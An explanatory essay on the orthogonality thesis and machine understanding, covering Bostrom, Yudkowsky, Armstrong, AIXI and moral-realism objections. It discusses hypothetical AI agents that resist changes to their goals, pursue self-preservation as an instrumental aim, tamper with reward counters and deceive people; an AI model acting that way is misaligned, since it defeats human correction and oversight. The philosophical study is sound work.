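# The orthogonality thesis, and whether machine understanding requires a body, a social life or a brain-like architecture

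## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what is machine understanding?

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, holds that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because, if it is true, nobody can count on a machine becoming kind just because it becomes more intelligent. A separate dispute in philosophy and cognitive science concerns whether a machine can understand anything without a body, a social life or a brain-like architecture.

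### Bostrom's statement and its limits

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a logically possible artificial agent. He writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't imply moving along the other. An artificial mind's only basic goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or maximise the number of paperclips in existence. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example of an agent with an arbitrary goal, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

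Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can be intelligent in this sense even if its goals are not sensible. He borrows a case from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary feelings about pain except that he never minds any pain due on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom argues similarly about objective moral truths. Even if they exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

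Someone who defines "intelligence" more broadly, to include good judgement about which goals to pursue, could reject Bostrom's statement of the thesis and still agree with him about every machine that engineers could build. Bostrom uses the narrow definition because he wants to work out what different systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without being reasonable.

The words "more or less" also allow for some exceptions, which Bostrom lists. Complex goals need memory, so a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold them. An agent arguably has a goal only if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These two requirements rule out only some pairings of low intelligence with complex goals. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid can exist, but it may not stay intelligent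 for long. None of these exceptions rules out the combination that worries people, which is high intelligence with a simple, alien goal.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination may not be easy to build. He also doesn't think superintelligent agents would be unpredictable. An observer might predict an agent's goals from what competent designers intended, or from the human brain that engineers had copied to make it. Without that information, an observer could still expect the agent to pursue intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, that help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this last idea the instrumental convergence thesis.

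### Three versions of the thesis

The phrase "could in principle" causes most of the confusion. Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing of intelligence and goal, even though some pairings are much more natural and likely than others. At least three different claims are called the orthogonality thesis.

The possibility version is the claim that, for almost any goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal could exist. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky takes this to mean that the space of possible designs contains at least one such agent, so a design that cannot hold a particular goal is not a counterexample. He mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make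 AIXI-tl want large diamonds to exist in the world, but some other design might want them.

The stronger, no-extra-difficulty version of the thesis is that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Yudkowsky explains it with a story about aliens who offer to pay humanity an enormous sum for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could then be at least as good at making them, without any blind spot or peculiar twist of mind. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible whether an agent is paid to pursue them or wants them for their own sake. This difficulty comes from the goal itself, so it doesn't count against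 the thesis. But if an agent found it unusually hard to go on wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them, Yudkowsky would accept that as evidence against the thesis.

Taylor reads the same version as a rough equation about the length of computer code:

length of the agent's code ≈ length of the code for its intelligence + length of the code for its goal + a constant

The claim could fail if some goals can reuse parts of the machinery that makes an agent intelligent. The code for those combinations of goal and intelligence would then be shorter than the sum in the equation, and they would be easier to come by than others.

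The practical version of the thesis is that intelligence predicts goals poorly among the agents that people actually build or that evolve. This is a statistical claim about those agents, so arguments about which agents could exist cannot settle it.

The paperclip maximiser shows how much the versions differ. If engineers trained a thousand machines of varying ability to want paperclips above all else, and found that the more able machines drifted towards other goals more often, that would be good evidence against the practical version, because ability would predict goals. It would not refute the possibility version, because one brilliant machine that kept its goal would be enough to make that version true of paperclips, and even a thousand failures would not show that such a machine is impossible.

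Suppose engineers build a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but only by adding a large extra component that stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. The machine would prove the possibility version for this goal and refute the no-extra-difficulty version. A survey that found no paperclip maximisers among today's most capable systems would not by itself show that intelligence predicts goals, because weak systems might not have this goal either if no customer ever asked for such a machine.

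The possibility version is enough to support a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* restates the thesis roughly as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. It does not follow that the system will probably have a bad one. Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from the thesis, both about what is possible. People could build a nice AI, but they could also try and fail, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

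Writers use "strong" for different versions of the thesis. Yudkowsky, followed by Taylor, uses it for the no-extra-difficulty version. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use it for the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can hold in any environment. Their weak thesis is that for almost any pairing there is some environment where it can hold. They describe a machine among powerful rivals who can partly observe its goals. The machine would do better if it visibly rewrote those goals so that it really wanted to keep its promises, and how it rewrote them would depend on its intelligence. Bostrom had already listed this kind of bargaining as a reason an agent might change its final goals. Miller and colleagues count it as an exception to the strong thesis only, and they accept that the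 full thesis applies to a machine with no serious rivals.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) defines the strong thesis as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. This is closest to the practical version, although Bennett offers a proof rather than a survey of real agents. The abstract of a revised version drops the word "strong" but keeps the claim, so the paper now seems to target the thesis as a whole. The post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange pairings of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent. Despite the post's title, this is mainly an argument against the practical version. A claimed refutation of "strong orthogonality" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which claim the author means.

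### What understanding is, and what might be necessary for it

Most parties to the dispute can start from the idea that understanding is a grasp of what words or situations mean, shown at least by correct use in new cases. A child who applies "fragile" only to the one vase her parents warned her about has not yet understood the word. If she later handles an egg with care and says why, she probably has. Part of the dispute is whether understanding involves anything more than this sort of performance.

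Understanding is easily confused with several related ideas. Grounding is what connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about, such as the word "lemon" to lemons. A world model is an internal representation of how some domain works that supports prediction. One can exist without the other. For example, a person using a street plan with no names on it can still predict that the second turning on the left leads to the square, but may not know which town the plan shows.

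Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, though some authors also count simulated bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, cognition is embodied when it depends deeply on features of the agent's body beyond the brain. One of its examples is the concept "in front of". People stand upright and move forwards, and they think of things as in front of them when those things are in their line of sight or along their path. A long, flat creature that moved backwards might have a very different concept, or none. The entry also cautions that some dependence on the body is uncontroversial. Even Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct, denied that the mind sits in the body like a pilot in a ship. Anyone who thinks embodiment matters therefore has to specify what kind of dependence they mean.

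Social participation means taking part in exchanges where other people correct participants and hold them to account, as opposed to reading records of such exchanges. A brain-like architecture copies the brain's organisation or physical workings, not only its outward performance.

A machine could have a body, a social life or a brain-like architecture without having the other two. A warehouse robot has a body but may never have to answer to anyone for what it does. A chip that imitates neurons could run without sensors, limbs or contact with others. A chatbot has no body but can be corrected by its users, though people may disagree about whether this counts as holding it to account in the relevant sense. An argument that understanding needs grounding, a connection between words and things, therefore doesn't show that it needs a body, because a body is only one proposed way to make that connection.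 An argument that understanding needs a body also doesn't support the claim that machines must resemble brains.

The word "required" is ambiguous too. The claim that understanding requires a body could mean that having a body is part of what understanding is, so that a machine without one could not understand, whatever its history and however well it performed. It could mean that a body is needed to acquire understanding but not to keep it. Or it could mean that a body is needed in practice, because other routes to understanding take too much data, computing power or time.

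We can tell these claims apart by imagining a robot that learns about the world by handling it. Engineers then copy everything it has learned into a computer that has no body. If a body is part of what understanding is, the copy understands nothing. If a body is needed only to acquire understanding, the copy may understand as much as the robot did. A bodiless machine that came to understand without copying a robot would refute both claims, but someone who thinks bodies are needed in practice could still reply that the machine cost too much to be practical.

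Researchers on social cognition, meaning the ability to make sense of other people, have drawn similar distinctions. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, separate three roles for social interaction. It can be the context in which social cognition happens, enable it, or be part of it. They argue that interaction is more than context and can sometimes replace mechanisms inside the individual. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that their scheme does not draw its distinctions clearly. It may also be hard to say whether constant corrections from users help a machine to understand or form part of its understanding.

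### Where the two disputes meet

Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not mention understanding, but predicting and planning across many situations seem to require some understanding of them. The dispute about machine understanding therefore bears on the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence includes understanding, and understanding comes only with certain needs or relationships, then some goals may come with intelligence. For example, a creature that had to keep itself alive in order to understand anything might be unable to become highly intelligent without caring about staying alive.

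Two recent critics of the thesis use this connection differently. Bennett argues that intelligence depends on embodiment and that every body favours some goals over others. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the constant work that living things must do to maintain themselves. He thinks today's chatbots are remarkably intelligent without having a drive to maintain themselves, so he does not conclude that intelligence needs a living body. He argues that chatbots absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that an intelligence without values could not tell what is relevant.

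How much such arguments could weaken the orthogonality thesis depends on the sense of "required". If a body is needed only in practice, agents without one are still possible, with the full range of goals, so the arguments threaten only the practical version of the thesis. To threaten the possibility version, a critic would have to show that understanding cannot exist without a body or a social relationship, and also that this requirement brings final goals that rule out others, such as a final interest in paperclips.

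People on either side who call their answer obvious are claiming more than that it is true. They are claiming that anyone who understands the terms can see it is true without much argument or evidence. They therefore have to say which version of the claim they mean and explain what the informed people who deny it have misread or overlooked. The possibility version is the best candidate for an obvious claim, but even there Yudkowsky offers a series of arguments and records some doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. As Yudkowsky understands him, Christiano gives a significant probability to the idea that only some achievable goals would remain stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves.

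Intuition is also unreliable here. Miller and colleagues grant that it seems absurd for a general intelligence to care only about paperclips, and they attribute this to people having only ever dealt with human minds. If that is a good reason to distrust the intuition that a brilliant machine would give up paperclips, it is also a reason to distrust the intuition that a machine that cares only about paperclips must be possible because we can imagine one, or that a machine without a body plainly cannot understand what it says.

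## Why think any level of intelligence can go with any goal?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need better support than the fact that people can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. One argument relies on the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky points out that if a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and each is another chance for the claim "no mind wants paperclips" to be false. But the same reasoning works for any property. Geraschenko (2016), in a critical comment on Yudkowsky's entry, compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, even though none does.

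Geraschenko also asks about agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis had told him that such preferences don't count as goals. He suspects that intelligence rules out other goals too, and he thinks the thesis becomes empty if "any goal" just means any goal that a powerful agent can have. Yudkowsky concedes that the number of possible minds isn't enough to prove the thesis, but replies that a paperclip maximiser should be possible even if an agent with circular preferences is not. To support that claim, he has to say something about how a paperclip maximiser would work.

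### One set of predictions, three goals

Suppose an agent runs a factory and has to choose between three plans. It predicts what each would produce:

| Plan | Paperclips | Vaccines | Paperclips × vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| C | 5 | 95 | 475 |

An agent that maximises paperclips chooses plan A. One that maximises vaccines chooses plan C, and one that maximises the product of the two numbers chooses plan B. The three agents agree on every fact, including how many vaccines plan A would yield. A programmer could turn one agent into another by changing the rule for picking a row, without changing the predictions.

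Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips has the same structure. The person who wants the money and the agent that wants paperclips for their own sake both have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policies would produce a great many. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on the payment.

Someone might object that a mind that cares only about paperclips has no curiosity, so it would never study electromagnetism and would end up with worse machines than a more curious rival. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would notice, just as the objector has, that studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips. This is convincing for an agent that already knows a good deal, but less so for a beginner, which has to decide what to study before it knows what will prove useful. Curiosity may be an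 efficient way to learn at that stage. If so, paperclip maximisers might be slower to become intelligent, which would count against the no-extra-difficulty version of the thesis but not against the possibility version.

The three-plan example also assumes that an agent could learn to make these predictions without already having a particular goal, and there is some reason to doubt that. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that an agent can do as well as possible with a mistaken model of its environment, provided that its mistakes don't affect its reward. They imagine a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser might never learn how many vaccines each plan would yield. If a programmer then switched its goal to vaccines,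 it would choose badly, at least until it had learned more.

Heylighen objects that classical decision theory assumes knowledge is independent of values. He argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of animals, but the argument for orthogonality doesn't require all three agents to learn the same facts, only that each can learn the facts that matter to its own goal. People can also use knowledge for purposes unrelated to why they acquired it, as when someone who studied metallurgy to please her father later uses it to make paperclips. To block the argument, a critic would need a goal whose relevant facts no agent with that goal could learn, though an agent with a different goal could. Heylighen's point about organisms doesn't provide one, though keeping knowledge and goals separate may be hard for an agent with limited computing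 power.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter formula

AIXI is a theoretical agent that has to learn everything from experience, a step missing from the earlier example. It comes from a theory that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this definition precise, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one. An intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be heavily biased.

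They then define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2,048. Σ means that the weighted rewards for all the environments in E are added together.

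Simple environments therefore count most toward the score, so Legg and Hutter's measure favors agents that prefer simple explanations. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one complex environment and fails in almost all the others. A crude program that tracks which actions have led to reward would score higher.

AIXI has the highest score of any agent. It considers every environment in E, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, because no program can work out K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as the theory's main difficulty, but cites approximations that offer some encouragement because they suggest the score can rise with more computing power and data.

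AIXI will learn to make paperclips in an environment that rewards making them, and vaccines in one that rewards making vaccines, using the same procedure for learning and planning in both cases. This is good evidence that general competence isn't tied to a particular task.

However, the formula doesn't show that a high score is compatible with every final goal, because Legg and Hutter place the reward inside the environment. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and they acknowledge that "in a sense its goal is fixed". AIXI in an environment that rewards making paperclips is therefore more like the person the aliens pay than like a paperclip maximiser.

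An agent that wanted something other than reward could score badly however clever it was. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the framework to allow punishments, and finds that an agent that ignores reward scores exactly 0 if the reference machine (the universal computer that fixes how long each program is) is suitably symmetric. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) identifies the agent with the lowest possible score as AIXI's "twin sister", which plans in the same way but tries to minimise reward. The paper points out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. In Bostrom's sense of intelligence, AIXI and its twin are equally intelligent and have opposite goals, so the pair illustrates orthogonality better than the formula does. If intelligence is defined as Υ, the most intelligent agent always wants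 reward, but this follows only from the definition.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes this restriction for ideal agents. It replaces AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists for every such function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and "continuous" here means roughly that events in the very distant future make less and less difference. These agents still deal with the world only through their actions and perceptions, so a goal about real paperclips, as opposed to the appearance of paperclips, would have to be translated into those terms.

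### From an ideal agent to a physically possible one

An agent that no computer can run is weak evidence about machines that could exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong tries to extend the argument to such machines. He considers the thesis false if taken literally, so he first narrows it. His exceptions are much like Bostrom's: goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals, but not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

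Armstrong starts from ideal agents. Any goal that someone can measure can be paired with a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever the signal rewards. The weakness is that AIXI is designed to maximize the signal itself, so if it were rewarded for making paperclips, it might tamper with the paperclip counter instead. Armstrong notes that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, which he leaves aside.

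He describes another ideal agent, a vast computer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to work out the future. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has a measurable goal. Such a computer could compare the number of paperclips in each future without relying on a counter in the factory, but it would still need a way to identify which arrangements of atoms are paperclips.

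Armstrong then imagines asking one of these impossible super-agents to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent could succeed, the machine is possible even though its designer is not, because whether a design works doesn't depend on whether its designer exists.

This argument has a weakness. The super-agent would find the best paperclip-maker that physics allows, but that machine might not be very intelligent, because for some unknown reason a finite machine might be unable to combine high intelligence with the goal of making paperclips. Armstrong responds that anyone who thinks an intelligent machine can't have a particular goal must also believe that the super-agent would fail to design one that does, and that a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years would fail too. They must believe that no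 training by rewards and no course of evolution could produce such a machine. They must also believe that no society, human or alien, could achieve the goal itself, even if it had ample resources and badly wanted to.

Armstrong says that all of these follow from the claim that no efficient machine with the goal can exist, so they add no independent evidence. But they make it easier to see what someone who denies the thesis must accept. For paperclips, this is very implausible, because a rich society determined to make paperclips would obviously make a lot of them. The society might be doing so for pay or under threat, though, so we need Yudkowsky's argument to extend the example to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

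Armstrong's earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, openly shifts the burden of proof. Its opening note says the paper will have succeeded if it forces people who assume a clever AI would discover the right morality to give positive arguments for their view. The draft treats the thesis as established for theoretical agents until someone produces a goal for which it fails, along with strong reasons why it must fail. The published paper drops that sentence. It also says that, for agents people could build, its arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it.

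Armstrong argues that engineers who could build an AI of roughly human ability could probably give it any goal that some human has had. This is already a wide range, since humans include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Engineers could widen it by building an AI from two parts. One part is capable and values its own survival above everything else. The other is a simple part that measures progress towards some goal, such as making paperclips, and erases the capable part if progress stops.

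Whether this machine has paperclips as its final goal is debatable. It passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is that an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. But the capable part makes paperclips only to stay alive. The design shows that people could direct a capable machine towards an arbitrary end, but it is weaker evidence that such a machine could pursue that end for its own sake.

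### Would all intelligent agents end up with the same goals?

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI. People would have to produce such a system by some process, perhaps repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes two views that would contradict the thesis. Incompleteness is the view that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the stronger view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. People who expect a superintelligent machine to become good usually have convergence in mind.

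Armstrong suspects that convergence sounds plausible mainly because of how people phrase it. It seems reasonable that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a useful check on intuition but not a proof, because a chess computer has no information about hunger, and people who believe in convergence are thinking of machines that have a great deal.

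A better argument considers what designers would do. Suppose a group of people, or an AI, wants to build a superintelligence that makes paperclips, but suspects that intelligent machines tend to abandon such goals. They would do everything they could to keep the machine's goal from changing, because a machine that abandoned it would make fewer paperclips. For intelligent machines to converge on a few goals, these efforts would have to fail for the vast majority of other goals, even when the designers know about the danger and the AI is redesigning itself.

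Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an agent's own choices. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to be murdered and can foresee that he would kill people if he took it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result.

These arguments show that a competent agent would usually try to keep its goal. Whether it could keep that goal through many rounds of redesign is partly a technical question. Yudkowsky cites mathematical work, as of early 2017, on agents that can reason about themselves and build successors with the same goals. These agents could have any utility function, but the computing time they needed grew roughly doubly exponentially, so they were far from practical.

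Armstrong also asks why anyone who expects designers to fail to give machines the intended goals should expect every machine to end up with the same ones. Accidents and faulty programming could just as easily produce a wider range of goals. He admits that his case is weaker against incompleteness, the claim that some kinds of goals are unreachable, because this is more plausible than the claim that nearly all of them are.

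His last major argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. That AI would ask the Oracle what each possible decision would lead to and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. The combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build an Oracle.

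This is the three-plan example again, with the Oracle filling in the table and the weaker AI picking the row. But the argument leaves out who thinks of the plans. A human-level AI would ask about the plans that occurred to it, and the best plan might be one that only a superintelligence would think of. The Oracle would then have to search for plans that produce many paperclips, which is a bigger job than predicting the results of plans it is given. Armstrong could reply that a superintelligence has to search for plans anyway, and that it would be strange if it could search only for plans that serve certain goals. That seems right, but it means the argument depends on reusable planning as well as reusable predictions.

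### Machines with a reason to change their goals

An intelligent agent will sometimes have a good reason to change its final goal. According to Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, this is likely when the agent expects that changing its goal will serve the old goal better than keeping it, the agent cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants.

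Miller and colleagues describe a case in which such an agent could not keep its old goal and simply behave as if it had changed. A villain has a gun and a scanner that can read the agent's utility function, and threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different one. The scanner would expose any pretence, so the action that best serves the old goal is to give that goal up.

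Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change what it wants. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or else get nothing, an agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents had changed themselves in this way, they would get nothing. A more intelligent agent would understand such situations better, so the goals it ended up with would depend partly on its intelligence.

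Competition could take this much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many machines that fight over scarce resources, share the same technology and die if they fall slightly behind. Suppose a machine gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to influencing the others, for example by really caring about keeping its word to allies. If the machines cannot agree on a limit, each has to devote nearly all of its utility function to this or die. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machines might all end up with almost the same goals, but that a stable mixture of aggressive and passive machines could emerge instead.

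These cases count only against the strong thesis as Miller and colleagues define it, which has to hold in every environment. A paperclip maximiser without serious rivals would have nobody to bargain with and face no scanner, so the possibility version is unaffected. Even the machine in the villain's story was an intelligent paperclip maximiser until it changed its goal for the sake of paperclips.

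The examples also don't suggest that intelligence leads to kindness. The villain could just as easily force a machine that made vaccines to start making paperclips, and Miller and colleagues say their analysis doesn't weaken the case for worrying about advanced AI. Their argument matters more for the practical version of the thesis. If powerful machines mostly operate among rivals that can inspect their goals, knowing how intelligent a machine is could help an observer guess its goals.

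## Would a more intelligent agent reason its way to moral goals?

The machines in Miller and colleagues' examples change their goals because doing so serves the goals they already have. Many people expect something else from a very intelligent machine. They think it would realise that making paperclips is pointless, or that killing people is wrong, and would change its goals for that reason. This objection to the orthogonality thesis has three premises:

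1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these moral truths.
3. An agent that discovered them would have some motivation to act on them.

The first premise is moral realism. The third comes from motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. The objection also requires that the moral motivation outweigh the agent's other motives and that morality forbid the goal in question, two assumptions that people often leave out.

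### Who denies the premises

The philosopher David Hume denied the third premise. He thought that a belief can move someone to act only when combined with a desire. Someone who believes there is water in the next room will get it only if she wants water. On Hume's view, the belief that an act is right likewise moves only people who want to do what is right. Moral externalists agree with him that a person can sincerely judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it.

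Moral anti-realists deny the first premise, and moral sceptics deny the second because they think nobody can know moral truths. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher considers what would follow if nothing really mattered and more intelligent agents saw this more clearly. Intelligence would not rule out any particular project, but it might lead an agent to treat all its projects as provisional, so that none was truly final.

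Few specialists seem to accept both realism and internalism. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to be externalists.

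*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, a post based on survey answers from a wider group of philosophers, estimates that 66% accept the thesis. The survey didn't ask about the thesis directly, so the post counts philosophers as accepting it unless they combined realism with internalism, and leaves out anyone whose answers were unclear. A commenter pointed out that a philosopher might accept internalism about humans and still think a machine could have any goal. The author agreed that the correct figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

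### Could the thesis survive if Hume is wrong?

Hume's theory would be enough to answer the objection, but philosophers still dispute it, and Bostrom does not rely on it. He gives three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate people on their own.

An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. A paperclip maximiser could judge that it ought to spare people, be somewhat motivated to spare them, and still want paperclips more. Danaher doubts this, because he thinks a moral belief would give the agent a decisive reason to act and so should motivate it very strongly. But people don't always do what they think they have decisive reason to do. A smoker may light another cigarette even though she is convinced that she should stop. To rule out an overriding desire, Danaher would need to show that moral beliefs defeat every other motive, which is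 a much stronger claim than internalism.

Bostrom also suggests that an agent could become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs of the motivating kind. Danaher replied in 2012 that accurate beliefs seem to be part of intelligence. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), he found Bostrom's suggestion harder to reject, because an agent may not need true beliefs about every subject to get what it wants. A paperclip maximiser that was wrong about the strength of steel would make fewer paperclips, but it is hard to see how being wrong about its duties would reduce its output. It might need to know what people believe about morality to predict or deceive them, but not whether those beliefs are true, just as an anthropologist can predict how members of a religion will behave without knowing whether the religion is true.

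Finally, Bostrom suggests that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. He adds that the thesis would still hold if they could make this system pursue any given final goal. Danaher rightly objects that this condition just restates the thesis. A system without beliefs would avoid the objection Bostrom is answering, but we would still need a reason to think it could pursue any given final goal.

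The first two suggestions protect the possibility version from ordinary internalism, but not from the view that every highly intelligent agent must discover the moral truth and that this knowledge always overrides its other motives. Danaher has some sympathy with the objection, but he thinks the philosophy is so uncertain and the stakes so high that people should act as if the thesis is true.

### Does planning ability rule out strange preferences?

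Danaher mainly objects that Bostrom dismisses richer notions of rationality too quickly. Bostrom grants that Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't mind any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, may be irrational, but says he could still be a flawless planner. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that if the man couldn't stay indifferent, it would be because of his skill at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

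Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, supports this complaint with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, because she is indifferent to pain on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is still in the future. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. Petersen says she seems to change her final goals twice a week, although Bostrom himself argues that intelligent agents have good reason to keep them.

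This is a good reason to doubt that Hortense could plan flawlessly over her whole life, even if she plans perfectly well on Monday for what she wants on Monday. But it gives us little reason to doubt that a paperclip maximiser could. Hortense has trouble because her wishes on different days conflict, whereas a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips every day and never needs to hire thugs to restrain itself. Intelligence might rule out inconsistent goals, as Geraschenko suggested about circular preferences, without ruling out goals that are merely pointless or cruel. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

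### The case from moral realism

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws a bolder conclusion from Parfit's example. The blogger argues that a fully rational person would stop ignoring pain on future Tuesdays, because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad pain is. Similarly, the blogger argues, a mind millions of times more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

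Bentham's Bulldog thinks such a mind would discover moral truths because planning ability is part of a general ability to reason. A machine that could take over the world would have to reason well about unfamiliar subjects, including mathematics. If it could discover mathematical truths, which are not facts about physical objects, it should be able to discover moral truths too. Evolution similarly shaped people to reproduce, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to work out what is right.

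These arguments make the second premise plausible for someone who already accepts the first. Ethics might be less useful to a paperclip maximiser than mathematics, but a good general reasoner would probably learn many things it had no use for. The third premise is more doubtful. Bentham's Bulldog supports it by arguing that someone who cared only about paperclips would, after experiencing pleasure, see that it was better than paperclips. The philosopher David Pearce makes a related claim, that nobody fully understands suffering without feeling it. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people can overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, but these people usually care about other things too, such as fairness, which could explain why they change.

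Commenters on the post pressed this point. One imagined a machine that could work out which moral rules were true but that nobody had programmed to follow them. Another described a program much like the factory agent with three plans, in which a separate line of code picks whichever predicted future contains the most paperclips. It would ignore suffering without being programmed to. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a system that could predict so much would probably have learned to through training, and that its general intelligence would make it care about other things. That could happen if the system's predictions and choices come from the same trained network. But in the commenter's design, even complete knowledge of ethics in the predictor need not affect which future the program picks.

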